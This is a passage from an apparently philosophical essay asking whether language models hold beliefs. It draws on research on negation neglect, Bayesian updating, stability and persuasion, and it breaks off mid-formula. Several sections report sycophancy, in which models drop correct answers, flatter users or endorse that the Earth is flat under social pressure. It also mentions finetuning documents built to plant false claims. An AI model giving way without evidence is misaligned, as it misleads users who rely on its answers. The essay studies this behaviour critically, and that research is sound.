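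Stammers thinks people hold plenty of beliefs that conflict with their other beliefs or don't respond to evidence. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He drew on these beliefs at different times without noticing the conflict. People prefer a lottery ticket with a high chance of winning to one with a low chance, then put a higher price on the second, and some defend both judgements when researchers point out the inconsistency. Others carry a lucky charm while believing that objects can't bring luck. In an example from Nomy Arpaly, Solomon grows up believing that women can't think abstractly, and still believes it after a year at college with women who do so all the time. Stammers counts these views as beliefs because the people consciously hold and avow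 them. She thinks some implicit attitudes respond to evidence better than Solomon's prejudice does.

I think this is a good objection to drawing the line by counting responses. Cats and dogs overlap in weight but are different kinds of animal for other reasons. Stammers likewise allows that awareness, control or avowal might separate implicit attitudes from beliefs.

The objection is weaker against Madva's condition. Solomon understands that a brilliant woman is evidence against his view, which is why he has to explain her away or ignore her. Lewis would have given up one of his three beliefs if he had drawn a map. Madeleine, by contrast, hears "John is not a mason" and asks what kind of mason he is. The way a state fails may therefore be more informative than how often it fails. But there is slight evidence that some implicit states do register negation, which is a problem for Madva.

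Levy's later work also shows how much unevenness belief can explain. In *Belief and the failure to act or infer*, Levy discusses philosophers who split belief into several kinds because people don't act on everything they profess. He argues that we don't need a new kind. People may resist evidence because they defer to experts they trust more. They may know too little about a subject, such as evolution, to see what follows from it. Or they may not believe what they say. In a survey by Levy and colleagues, 104 people endorsed an invented theory that the Canadian military was breeding giant, super-intelligent raccoons. Among them, 68 per cent also called man-made global warming a hoax, compared with 14 per cent of the 940 people who rejected the raccoon theory.

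Levy isn't discussing implicit attitudes there, but the same alternatives apply to a language model. If the model uses a fact in one answer but ignores it in another, it may have learned too little about the fact to draw the consequences, or post-training may have shaped one of the answers. We would need to rule out both explanations before inferring that the model stores the fact as something other than a belief.

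### What models learn from denials

Negation is easier to test in a language model than in a person, because researchers can control the text it learns from. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne and colleagues (May 2026) finetuned models on documents that presented a claim and also said that it was false. The models answered as if the claims were true 2.5 per cent of the time before this training and 88.6 per cent afterwards. When the documents left out the denials, the figure after training was 92.4 per cent, only 3.8 percentage points higher.

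In an invented example, a document describes the opening of a bridge between Dublin and Holyhead, and says in separate sentences that the story is untrue. A model trained on such documents would tend to answer as though the bridge existed. The models could understand the denials, because they correctly treated the claims as false when the same documents were in their context. But when models were trained on sentences with the negation inside the claim, such as "there is no bridge between Dublin and Holyhead", they mostly learned that the claim was false.

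Mayne and colleagues call their measure a belief rate, but it counts answers, and whether those answers reflect beliefs is the question at issue.

Training does badly on both of Madva's tests. It had nearly the same effect when a separate sentence denied the claim as when nothing did, although the two kinds of document say opposite things. Moving the denial into the claim changed the result, although the message stayed the same. But training isn't blind to negation in the way that Madva thinks implicit attitudes are. "There is no bridge between Dublin and Holyhead" puts the word "bridge" near both place names, so a process that registered only which words occur together would have learned the wrong thing from it.

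One possible explanation is that training rewards accurate prediction. Storing the details helps a model predict a long description of the bridge, and a separate sentence calling the story false doesn't make those details less useful. When "no" is part of the claim, the model has to take it into account to predict the sentence well. This fits Zhang's finding that models take shortcuts when the text allows them. But this explanation doesn't show why a model that was also trained to predict the denials fails to repeat them when asked about the bridge.

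### Could the models be reasoning sensibly?

The models may be drawing a reasonable conclusion from strange evidence. People don't usually write many detailed documents about an event that never happened and deny it in each one. When an official keeps denying a detailed story, readers sometimes conclude that it is partly true. A model might have learned from its pretraining text that detail is a better guide to truth than a disclaimer.

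We can get a rough idea of how strong this evidence would have to be by treating the belief rates as probabilities, which strictly they aren't. Bayes' rule says that evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To go from 2.5 to 88.6 per cent, the ratio would have to be

$$\frac{0.886/0.114}{0.025/0.975} \approx 303$$

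Documents that call a story false would have to be about 300 times more likely to appear if the story were true, which is very hard to accept for ordinary text. The models also reached the opposite conclusion when they read the documents in context, which counts against it too. A defender could answer that training exposes a model to many more documents than it reads at once, and that their number makes the story credible. Putting a large set of the documents into the context would test this. If the model still rejected the claim, it would be difficult to describe training as the same reasoning applied to more evidence.

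A related defence is that people do the same thing, though how far they do is disputed. Deutsch and Strack predict that hearing "most Arabs do not support terrorism" may strengthen an implicit link between Arabs and terrorism, even in someone who agrees with the sentence. Levy and Madva both cite evidence of this insensitivity to negation. Stammers points out that some of it appears only without special training, and that other implicit responses do take account of "not".

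Even if Levy and Madva are right about people, the comparison with finetuned models is limited, because the models give the wrong answer when asked directly. The people in these experiments correctly report that they like the alien who stops the scream and that the source in the Pokémon video was foolish. Only an indirect measure shows that they neglect some of the information. The models show no conflict between what they say and how they otherwise respond, and that kind of conflict led philosophers to look for a category besides belief.

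### Patchiness, or two ways of taking in information

Levy's claim is about a single state that responds to some evidence and not to other evidence. Mayne and colleagues compare two processes, reading a document in context and training on it. They show that a model can register a denial through one process and miss it through the other, and so give opposite answers from identical text. This difference between processes doesn't show that a single state is patchy in Levy's sense.

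A faulty process can also produce a real belief. If you mishear "the bridge isn't open" as "the bridge is open", your belief is false, but you'll still set off for the bridge like anyone else who thinks it's open. Similarly, a model might acquire the claim about Dublin and Holyhead by missing a denial, and then use it to work out that ferry companies will lose business.

To find out whether the stored claim is a patchy endorsement, we would have to test the model after training. In new conversations, we could tell one copy of the finetuned model that there is no bridge and another that the reports of a bridge were false, then ask each how to drive from Dublin to Wales. If both revise the route and stop predicting trouble for the ferries, the claim responds to negation as a belief should, at least for the length of the conversation. If the model accepts the correction and repeats it when asked,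 but still gives a route over the bridge, the state looks much more like the patchy endorsement Levy describes.

Stammers's objection suggests comparing the model's response to the bridge with its response to something it learned in the ordinary way, such as the location of the Channel Tunnel. We should tell the model, for the sake of the test, that the tunnel has closed, and then ask it the same kinds of question. If it fails just as often to take account of the closure in its answers, its response to the bridge would show only that it uses what it knows unevenly, not that it has a separate kind of state.

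## Evidence-responsiveness: whether models revise for the right reasons

If you tell a model that the Channel Tunnel has closed and it still sends a driver through it, the model has made a mistake, but it may still have a belief about the tunnel. Philosophers make two different claims about belief and evidence. One is that people ought to revise their beliefs when the evidence turns against them. The other is that a state which can't respond to evidence isn't a belief at all, and must be something else, such as a supposition or a pretence. The first claim gives us no reason to deny that a stubborn state is a belief. If anything, it suggests that the state is a belief, because we don't call a daydream about ruling Sweden irrational for going against the evidence.

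Helton (2020), in *If You Can’t Change What You Believe, You Don’t Believe It*, tries to derive the claim about what belief is from the claim about what people ought to do. Slightly simplified, the argument is:

1. If you believe something and have strong, undefeated evidence against it, rationality requires you to revise the belief.
2. Rationality can require you to revise a state only if you are able to, given the psychological mechanisms and skills you already have.
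3. So you are able to revise any of your beliefs in response to such evidence.

You can be able to revise a belief without being inclined to, and the ability needn't be voluntary. People can fall asleep or recognise a friend's voice without choosing to. But the ability has to be one you have now. Someone who knows no Mandarin isn't irrational for ignoring what a Mandarin text says, even though she could take lessons. If only your fondness for a friend stops you from accepting that she stole from you, you still count as able to accept it, because you aren't missing a mechanism or a skill.

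Helton's view has an awkward consequence. Sheryl learns from good evidence that the farmers' market is on Fridays, and then a small brain lesion makes her unable to change her mind about it. She sees flyers saying that the market has moved to Sundays, and even comes across it on a Sunday, but she still turns up every Friday. She sincerely says that it's on Fridays and draws conclusions from that. Helton says she doesn't believe it. None of these signs guarantees a belief on its own, since people can act on a pretence, reason from a supposition and sincerely say things they don't believe. But it's harder to accept that someone as ordinary as Sheryl lacks the belief when she shows all three signs together.

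### What the commentators objected to

Discussing an earlier version of the view in Helton's *The Revisability View of Belief*, the philosopher Michael Bishop imagines a twin of Sheryl who has the same lesion but never sees a flyer. That version allowed the twin a belief because she never fails to respond to any evidence, even though the two women's brains may be identical until the first flyer appears. Helton replied by requiring instead that the person would revise the state if she met the evidence, just as a glass can be breakable though nobody ever drops it. The same correction applies to two copies of one model, which can't differ in what they believe just because a user has challenged only one of them.

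Bishop also describes a gambler who bets on two propositions and on a third that he knows follows from them. The third is too complicated for him to revise, so on Helton's view he doesn't believe it, although he bets on it in the same way. Helton agrees, and says that he bets on all three because he accepts them but believes only two. She concedes that whether a state is a belief then adds nothing to the explanation of what he does. This is a serious drawback if we wanted the word "belief" to explain behaviour, as many people do when they ask why GPT-4 pairs Ben with the office.

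Neil Van Leeuwen agrees with most of Helton's conclusions but not with her argument for them. If Pam and Fritz say their dog ought to come when they call, we can't infer that the dog is able to. It may be deaf, in which case they were wrong about what it ought to do. Helton answers that her argument also relies on experiments showing that people can revise a wide range of their views. If people could revise hardly any, she would give up the requirement that beliefs be revisable, because humans clearly have many beliefs. We can't check the requirement this way for language models, since it's an open question whether they have any beliefs. We therefore have to find out what they can revise before we say what they ought to revise.

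In *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, Flores defends a similar requirement with a different argument. Flores argues that the concept of belief is useful because it picks out the states for which we can sensibly ask for and offer reasons. This makes the question about a model more practical, since we can test whether giving it reasons has any effect.

### Delusions and stubborn convictions

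Delusions are the obvious test of whether beliefs must respond to evidence. Bortolotti (2009), in *Epistemic rationality and the definition of delusions*, grants that delusions don't respond to evidence but denies that beliefs have to, because some ordinary beliefs also resist it. Flores (2021), in *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness*, argues that people with delusions can respond to evidence, but that other factors mask this capacity. A mask hides a capacity without removing it, just as padding keeps a glass from breaking but leaves it fragile. For delusions, the masks include strange perceptual experiences, a wish to keep the belief, and biases in how people weigh alternatives.

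One patient, LU, believed she was dead. When her examiners asked how she had known her grandmother was dead, she said her grandmother's eyes were closed and she didn't move. LU admitted that she herself was moving and talking, and became less certain. Within a week the delusion seemed to have gone. Another patient, J.K., agreed that dead people can't normally feel their hearts beat, but insisted she was an exception. Flores takes this as moderate support for a capacity to respond to evidence too, since J.K. understood what the evidence would normally show. LU's case is much better evidence, because a person can understand an objection without being able to change their mind in response, and Sheryl might also understand the flyers perfectly well.

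The requirement risks being too easy to meet if every failure to revise can be blamed on a mask, because then no failure could show that the capacity is missing. In reply to a commenter's related worry, Helton held that a state counts as revisable even if it changes only after long exposure to evidence. Anyone who claims that a capacity is masked should therefore identify at least one condition in which the state does change for the right reason. Helton adds that the masks in machines may be quite different from those in people, so we can't assume that what helps a person reconsider will help a model.

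### Two routes of revision

A language model can take in new information for one conversation through its context, or lastingly through training. A deployed model can't start its own training.

Suppose a model learned in training that Sheryl's market is on Fridays, and the market has since moved to Sundays. One user pastes in the flyer, and the model says "Sunday" and plans the user's weekend around that. The next user has no flyer, and the model says "Friday". Can the model revise what it learned?

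The fact that a model can be retrained isn't enough to show that it responds to evidence. Helton counts only revisions that a subject can make itself, with its present mechanisms and skills, and retraining looks more like something developers do to a model. She also says that implicit biases wouldn't be beliefs if people could remove them only by conditioning. But she leaves open which processes count as rational, so we can't dismiss training just because it works by many small adjustments. We should judge it by whether the result follows what the text says, and Mayne and colleagues found that models often learn a claim from documents that deny it.

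That leaves revision within the context. Consider Nora, who believes that the market is on Fridays and then loses the ability to form lasting memories after an injury. You show her the flyer. She says, "Oh, it's on Sunday now," and rearranges her weekend, but half an hour later she is planning to go on Friday again. It would be very odd to say she has no belief about the market. She notices the conflict, trusts the flyer for a good reason and changes her plans, whereas Sheryl doesn't change her mind even with the flyer in her hand. Helton's requirement doesn't include a minimum time for a revision to last, so fixed weights alone don't prevent a model from meeting it. A product that saves notes between conversations also gives a model roughly what a notebook would give Nora.

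One could object that Nora's old belief comes back unaltered, so perhaps the flyer only overrode it for a while. The best answer is that what she believes depends on what she is prepared to rely on, and for half an hour that was Sunday. We can say the same about a model only if the belief belongs to the running conversation, or to a character that lasts as long as the conversation, because the conversation doesn't change the weights. Anyone who attributes beliefs to a deployed model's weights has to explain how those weights could revise anything. On Helton's view, if they can't, they have no beliefs.

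### Testing whether a model updates correctly

Switching from "Friday" to "Sunday" is a crude kind of revision, because most evidence should change how confident we are without reversing the answer. Let $H$ be the claim that the market is on Fridays, and suppose a model gives it a probability of 0.9. It then reads a flyer $E$ that would be nine times likelier to exist if $H$ were false. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

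$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)} = \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{1}{9} = 1$$

Odds of 1 are a probability of 0.5, so the model should now be undecided. A second, independent flyer of the same strength should lower the probability to 0.1, whichever flyer the model reads first. If the model reads a leaflet about dental care instead of the flyers, the probability should stay at 0.9, because the leaflet is equally likely either way.

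Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, both of which are now old, on whether their confidence follows this pattern. The models answered questions with various kinds of evidence in the prompt and said how confident they were. These are GPT-4o's results on science questions:

| Evidence in the prompt | Average confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
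| None | 0.925 | 73% |
| True and relevant | 0.986 | 91.5% |
| Conflicting with the truth | 0.875 | 67.5% |
| True, with some conflicting sentences added | 0.977 | 90.5% |
| Irrelevant, taken from another question | 0.861 | 70% |
| Right answer reached by a guess or vague memory | 0.902 | 88% |

True evidence raised confidence, as it should. But irrelevant evidence, which should have changed nothing, lowered it slightly more than conflicting evidence did. In the last row, GPT-4o got many more questions right by using answers that somebody had merely guessed, but its confidence fell a little. Perhaps this was because the source was poor, though Kim and colleagues found no consistent sign of such an effect across the models and methods they tried.

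The comparison is flawed, however, because Bayes' rule describes how the probability of one fixed claim should change, while the models reported confidence in whichever answer they gave, and the evidence could change that answer. On a set of school maths problems, conflicting evidence raised GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence from 0.74 to 0.931, while its accuracy fell from 7.8 to 2.3 per cent. The model may have accepted the misleading working it had just read and been confident in the wrong answer that followed. That would be a gullible response to the evidence rather than a failure to respond to it. To tell which occurred, we would have to ask for the probability of the same answer before and after the model saw the evidence.

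Tests from 2026 avoid this problem by asking about a fixed set of possibilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses a game called ProteinWorld, in which a model classifies an imaginary protein by choosing experiments and reading the results. The names and probabilities are new in every game, so the model can't have learned them in training. The researchers set the starting probabilities, calculate what a perfect Bayesian would conclude from the same results, and measure how far the model's probabilities are from that. Models violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. With reasoning, modern models calculated the right probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of data. When the mathematics had no exact solution, they came close if they could also run code.

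This is roughly what a masked capacity would look like on Helton's view. If a model can already write out its reasoning, making it answer at once may hide that skill, much as hurrying can hide a person's. Letting the model run code seems no more of a problem than letting a person use a pencil. But the researchers supply the starting probabilities, so the model doesn't have to give up anything it was committed to. A student can correctly calculate how likely a fictional patient is to have a disease without believing that the patient exists. ProteinWorld shows that models can work out what evidence implies, which is necessary for rational revision, but it doesn't show that they revise what they learned in training in the same way.

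Other results are less favorable. Jiang and Efroni (2026), in *BayesBench*, gave evidence to seven models over several turns of conversation. Larger models were better at inferring the hidden facts, and occasionally matched the Bayesian answer, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models decided whether to convict a defendant over three rounds of evidence. They discounted weak late evidence when it contradicted stronger evidence they had already seen. They still deviated from Bayes' rule when told to follow it. Yet the large models could accurately imitate several other ways of updating when the prompt specified them, including the biased updating of people who don't want to change their minds.

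This ability to imitate makes some impressive results hard to interpret. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) compared how models and people changed their beliefs after seeing headlines. GPT 5.2 came closest to the human pattern, with a correlation of 0.861, while Llama exaggerated the changes. But people's reactions to headlines depend partly on their politics, so a model that reproduces them has predicted how people respond, which is different from weighing the headlines as evidence.

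Even a model that gives the right probability may have lost track of how much evidence lies behind it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) addresses this with coin tosses. It adds 8, 16 or 32 new outcomes to a record, in various orders, and asks for the next one. To see why this is useful, suppose that one record has 4 heads in 8 tosses and another has 40 in 80. If every possible bias of the coin was equally likely beforehand, the probability of heads on the next toss is

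$$\frac{\text{heads} + 1}{\text{tosses} + 2}$$

which is 0.5 for both. Now add 8 tosses with only 2 heads. The probability falls to 7/18, or about 0.39, for the short record, but only to 43/90, or about 0.48, for the long one. A model that moved equally far in both cases would have responded to the new tosses while ignoring how much it already knew.

### Giving way without evidence

A state can also fail to respond properly to evidence by changing too easily. *The paradox of delusions* points out that researchers describe delusions sometimes as rigid and sometimes as unduly swayed by very little evidence. In chat models, the familiar failure is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. For example, a model gives the right answer, the user says "I don't think so", and the model apologises and gives a wrong one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o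 because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. Post-training on human preferences may encourage sycophancy, since people often prefer agreement.

Helton explains in an earlier paper why a change of this kind doesn't count as rational revision, which has to meet three conditions. It must be a response to evidence, so losing a belief because lightning struck you doesn't qualify. It must go in the direction that the evidence supports. And it must come about in the right way. Suppose you read in a reliable newspaper that the government has captured an extraterrestrial, fall off your chair in shock, and hit your head so hard that you lose your belief that extraterrestrials don't exist. The evidence caused this change and supports it, but the change came about through a head injury, so it fails the third condition.

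A sycophantic model fails the first condition if it changes its answer because the user is displeased, since displeasure isn't evidence about the answer. It fails even when the user is right, because it would have changed its answer just as readily if the user had been wrong. It may also have changed only what it says, just as employees who tell an overbearing boss "Good point" often haven't changed their minds.

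Disagreement can be evidence, though, and a model that ignored it completely would also be making a mistake. Suppose that users object to 20 per cent of a model's right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. If it starts with a confidence of 0.9, an objection should change the odds to

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.2}{0.6} = 3$$

which is a probability of 0.75. The model should become less sure and perhaps check its work, but it shouldn't change its answer. If users object to right and wrong answers equally often, it shouldn't move at all. Repeating the objection adds little, because a user who was wrong the first time will probably say the same thing again.

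A sycophantic model may still be able to respond to evidence. People give in to pushy friends on subjects where a good argument would also have persuaded them, and social pressure could hide the same capacity in a model. We need to know whether reasons make a difference when the pressure is held constant. Sources may make a difference, since Kim and colleagues found that models reported more confidence when the evidence came from a reputable authority than when it came from an anonymous post. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) makes a closer comparison. It presents the same information either as "something else you learned" or as something that "someone said", and measures how much the model's probability for one hypothesis changes. Hearsay should usually change it less if there is no other reason to trust the speaker.

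The market flyer would allow a similar test for sycophancy. The user pastes in either this year's flyer or one from ten years ago. With each flyer, the user is polite in some conversations, and in others is annoyed and insists that the model is wrong. A model that responds to evidence should shift its answer much more for the new flyer than for the old one, and by about the same amount whatever the user's mood.

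## Stability: what it means when an association shifts with context

A user's mood, the wording of a question or the preceding conversation can change without giving the model any reason to revise its claim that the market is on Friday. A belief should survive such changes, partly because we use beliefs to plan and to predict what people will do. If you stopped thinking the market was on Friday whenever somebody mentioned football, you couldn't plan a weekend around it, and your friends couldn't predict where you would be.

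Stability in this sense is compatible with responding to evidence. Helton requires that strong evidence could change a belief, while stability requires only that the belief not change without such evidence. Sheryl, who turns up every Friday regardless of what is on the flyers, is stable but not responsive. A sycophantic model is neither stable nor responsive to evidence. So a changed answer doesn't count against a model until we know whether the context gave it a reason to change.

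### Leitgeb's condition

Leitgeb (2014), in *The Stability Theory of Belief*, uses probability to make the idea exact for a rational person. On this theory, you believe a proposition if its probability is high and would stay high whatever else you learned, as long as what you learned was consistent with it. If "high" means more probable than not, a proposition $A$ is stable when

$$P(A \mid E) > \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every possible } E \text{ consistent with } A$$

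Suppose you give a probability of 0.45 to the market being on Friday, 0.35 to Saturday and 0.20 to Sunday. The table shows the probabilities of three claims before and after you rule out one day.

| What you learn | "Friday" | "Friday or Saturday" | "Friday or Sunday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Not Friday | 0 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Not Saturday | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Not Sunday | 0.56 | 1 | 0.56 |

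Friday is the most likely day, but "Friday" is unstable because its probability starts below a half. "Friday or Saturday" never falls below 0.64, so you can believe it. "Friday or Sunday" starts at 0.65 but drops to 0.36 if you learn that the hall is closed on Fridays, so a high starting probability isn't enough. You can quickly check any claim by comparing the least likely possibility it includes with everything it leaves out. "Friday or Saturday" passes because Saturday's 0.35 is more than Sunday's 0.20.

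News that contradicts a stable belief can still overturn it, because the stability condition doesn't apply to such news. For example, learning that the market is on Sunday can overturn the belief that it is on "Friday or Saturday". News consistent with the belief can also weaken it, as when ruling out Friday lowers its probability from 0.80 to 0.64.

*Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* describes two serious drawbacks of the simpler view that you believe whatever you think is probable enough. You could believe two things separately without believing them together, and your beliefs could contradict one another. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.99 chance of losing. If 0.95 were enough for belief, you would believe of every ticket that it will lose, and also that one of them will win. Leitgeb's condition prevents this because it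 requires the probability to stay above 0.5, and the probability that ticket 1 loses falls to 0.5 if you learn that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2.

But the result depends on how finely you divide up the possibilities. If you distinguish only "my ticket wins" from "my ticket loses", losing is stable at 0.99. Staffel (2015), in *Beliefs, buses and lotteries*, argues that rational belief can't be stably high probability, partly because of lottery tickets and partly because of purely statistical evidence. If 90 per cent of the nurses in a hospital are women and an unnamed nurse leaves you a note, the probability that a woman wrote it is 0.9. That probability is stable if you consider only whether the writer was a woman or a man, but it still seems rash to believe outright that a woman wrote it.

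The same problem arises for a model that has learned how often "nurse" occurs with "she". Its stereotype could be stable, and we might still hesitate to call it a belief about any particular nurse. Conversely, a state could fail Leitgeb's condition and still be a belief of some kind, if there are many kinds of all-or-nothing belief that each play only some of the roles Leitgeb gives to belief. *Pluralism about Belief States* (2015) suggests this possibility in reply to Leitgeb.

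### Measuring stability inside a model

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, turned the all-or-nothing condition into a score. They imagine a model that gives "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equal support when each is considered alone, but also rates "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. The true claim about Oslo is therefore more fragile than the one about Paris.

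To calculate the score, they first trained a probe to sort statements into true, false and neither. The "neither" statements were about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk. If the probe's likeliest output for a statement was "true", they counted it as one of the model's beliefs. They then took each belief $A$ together with every other statement $x$ that the probe hadn't labelled false, gave the model the sentence "Given $x$, $A$", and used another probe to estimate how probable $A$ is given $x$. The score is the share of these statements that leave $A$ probable enough:

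$$\gamma(A) = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ for which } P(A \mid x) > t}{\text{number of } x}$$

The threshold $t$ is the lowest probability of truth among the model's beliefs. If there are 2,000 other statements and the probability of $A$ stays above $t$ for 1,760 of them, $A$ scores 0.88. Leitgeb's condition would require a score of 1. The comparison is only approximate, because a probe with three outputs can classify a statement as "true" at a probability only slightly above a third, so $t$ can be lower than a half.

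Dies and colleagues tested 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, all released in 2024 or early 2025. The typical model's stability score averaged 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for the medical uses of drugs. Larger models weren't consistently more stable. A claim's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in its score, so the score measures something beyond probability. The same claims also tended to be unusually fragile across models, although this could partly be because all the models received the same statements and the same kind of probe.

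I wouldn't put much weight on the figure of 0.88. Most of the paired statements are unrelated, so learning that Surat is in India shouldn't change the probability that Oslo is in Norway. A drop might be the instability we are looking for, but it might also mean that the model or the probe handles odd sentences poorly. When Dies and colleagues estimated the conditional probabilities differently, the scores clustered near 1. The two methods agreed better on which claims were more stable.

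They also tested whether the score predicts what happens in a conversation. They matched claims that the probe found about equally probable but that differed in stability, asked the model whether each was true, and then added three objections from a disagreeing user. With $u_k$ as the probability of the model's original answer after $k$ objections, they measured its movement as

$$M = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} |u_k - u_{k-1}|$$

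For example, if the probability goes from 0.95 to 0.90, then 0.80, then 0.85, $M$ is about 0.07. The less stable claims had a higher average $M$ in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. However, the differences were small, with a median of 0.011 for cities and 0.026 for medicine, and the 95 per cent confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36 cases. $M$ also doesn't distinguish between a model that grows more confident under pressure and one that grows less confident.

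Dies and colleagues warn against simply trying to raise the score, since a mistake that resisted every piece of evidence would be very stable.

### What a long context does

An assistant may work through a long conversation or an entire book, so three short objections are a mild test. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them something to do, and then asked the question again. For moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns, some models debated each other, and others faced a model that spent ten rounds trying to change their answers. For political questions, the models read up to 80,000 words or researched a topic on the web.

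Geng and colleagues measured behaviour as well as stated opinions. They looked at which tool or action a model chose when each option implied a position. Choosing a vegan restaurant, for instance, suggests support for veganism. GPT-5-mini, another language model, judged which position each action reflected. The table gives the percentage of cases that shifted for two models that their developers have since replaced.

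| Activity | GPT-5: stated opinion | GPT-5: behaviour | Claude 4 Sonnet: stated opinion | Claude 4 Sonnet: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7 | 40.6 | 24.9 | 40.0 |
| Persuasion with information | 72.7 | 43.3 | 27.2 | 37.8 |
| Reading | 13.5 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| Web research | 1.7 | 9.9 | 10.6 | 14.9 |

We can't compare the top two rows directly with the bottom two because the questions were different. Geng and colleagues also chose safety requests that one model accepted and the other refused, so the responses had plenty of room to change.

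The large shifts in debates can be consistent with stability, because a good argument about a moral dilemma is a reason to reconsider. It is more worrying that GPT-5 changed its stated opinion 64.4 per cent of the time when the other model appealed to the support of high-status people, compared with 72.7 per cent when the other model offered relevant facts. I would have expected a bigger gap if GPT-5 had been weighing reasons, though other people's views may be some evidence on moral questions.

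In debate and persuasion, GPT-5's opinions changed more than its behaviour, while the reverse was true of Claude. Stated opinions shifted in the early rounds, and behaviour shifted more as the conversation went on. A model may therefore state a new opinion without yet acting on it, or act differently while still stating its old one.

Part of the gap may come from the measurements. GPT-5's behaviour shifted between 40.0 and 43.9 per cent of the time in all of these conditions, so the kind of persuasion made almost no difference. Perhaps its choice of tools is erratic and would often change even without a debate. Shifts became more common over longer conversations, which suggests that erratic choice isn't the full explanation. To check, researchers could give the model the same task twice without any debate and subtract that rate of change from the rate measured after debate.

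In the reading experiment, stated opinions moved towards the politics of the text. Geng and colleagues tested whether specific information was responsible by masking up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to a question. On a selection of conservative texts, Grok 4 still shifted between 83 and 90 per cent of the time, about as often as with the full text. They conclude that the shift comes mainly from framing that builds up over the whole text. I'm not convinced, because a book that argues for one view throughout will still contain plenty of argument after losing 200 sentences, and Grok also shifted between 77 and 90 per cent of the time when given only the related sentences from those texts.

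### Claims that ought to stay fixed

We'd expect political opinions to shift. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) uses claims we'd expect to stay fixed: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. In the paper, a core belief is one on which many other beliefs depend. This is different from certainty. You may be quite certain what you had for breakfast, but very little else would have to change if you were wrong. Giving up belief in the Moon landings would mean giving up a large part of the historical and scientific record.

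Each model first rejected a false statement, such as "the Earth is flat", and then faced 20 turns of pressure from a user. The user appealed to friendship or trust, questioned whether a model trained on text can know anything, and used the model's earlier concessions against it, but never offered specific evidence against its answer. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving in if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgement about the true one, but not if it only admitted some uncertainty.

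All eight models available in October 2025 eventually withdrew all five claims, usually within three to eight turns. Their eight successors, tested in February 2026 and including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, took longer, and some maintained their claims despite the appeals to friendship. They still withdrew their claims in response to arguments about their training. Typically, a model conceded that its confidence only reflected statistics, applied this to the claim, and then withdrew it.

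Sokol and colleagues think a system with core beliefs would have protected the claim even when it couldn't answer the argument. This needn't be mere stubbornness. Suppose you have accepted some premise $Y$, and the user correctly points out that $Y$ implies that $X$ is false. Probability theory then requires that

$$P(Y) \le 1 - P(X)$$

If you are 99.99 per cent sure that the Earth is round, $Y$ can't be more than 0.01 per cent likely, however plausible it sounded when you agreed to it, so the sensible response is to take back $Y$. When they gave in, none of the models kept its original claim while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument.

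But the standard for giving in was quite low. In the published results, a model counts as giving in at a given turn if it did so in at least one of five conversations. A model that gave in one time in ten would have about a 41 per cent chance ($1 - 0.9^5$) of being counted. The results also group suspending judgement with saying that the Earth is flat. And Sokol and colleagues didn't test people, some of whom might suspend judgement about nearly anything after 20 rounds with a determined sceptic. A student who concedes in a philosophy seminar that she can't know she has hands will still act as though she has them.

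### Four explanations of a changed answer

The student's case suggests that someone can say "I no longer hold that" without having changed their belief. If a model outputs "The Earth is round" at the start of a conversation and "The Earth is flat" at the end, there are at least four possible explanations.

- **A changed belief:** the model now takes the Earth to be flat.
- **An answer about a fiction:** it is going along with a story, or playing a character who thinks the Earth is flat.
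- **A changed reading of the question:** it takes the same words to ask for something else, such as what the user thinks or whether anyone can be absolutely certain.
- **No settled state:** it had no stable view to begin with, and the wording of each message determined what it said.

Sokol and colleagues tried to exclude fiction by discouraging the models from accepting claims hypothetically and by not counting answers that the models openly presented as hypothetical. These measures can't detect pretence that a model doesn't announce. In one conversation, GPT-4o agreed that the Earth is flat and then described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp. Sokol and colleagues point out that human beliefs also spread to related claims, but a good storyteller also adds details that fit the story.

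They suggest looking inside the model to see whether its representation of the claim changes at the moment it gives in. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, by Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, shows why this might not settle the matter. They studied Gemma 3, an open model, with a probe that they trained on yes-or-no questions of fact. For each question $q$, they gave the model both the true answer $a^+$ and the false answer $a^-$, and compared the probe's scores $\phi$:

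$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big]$$

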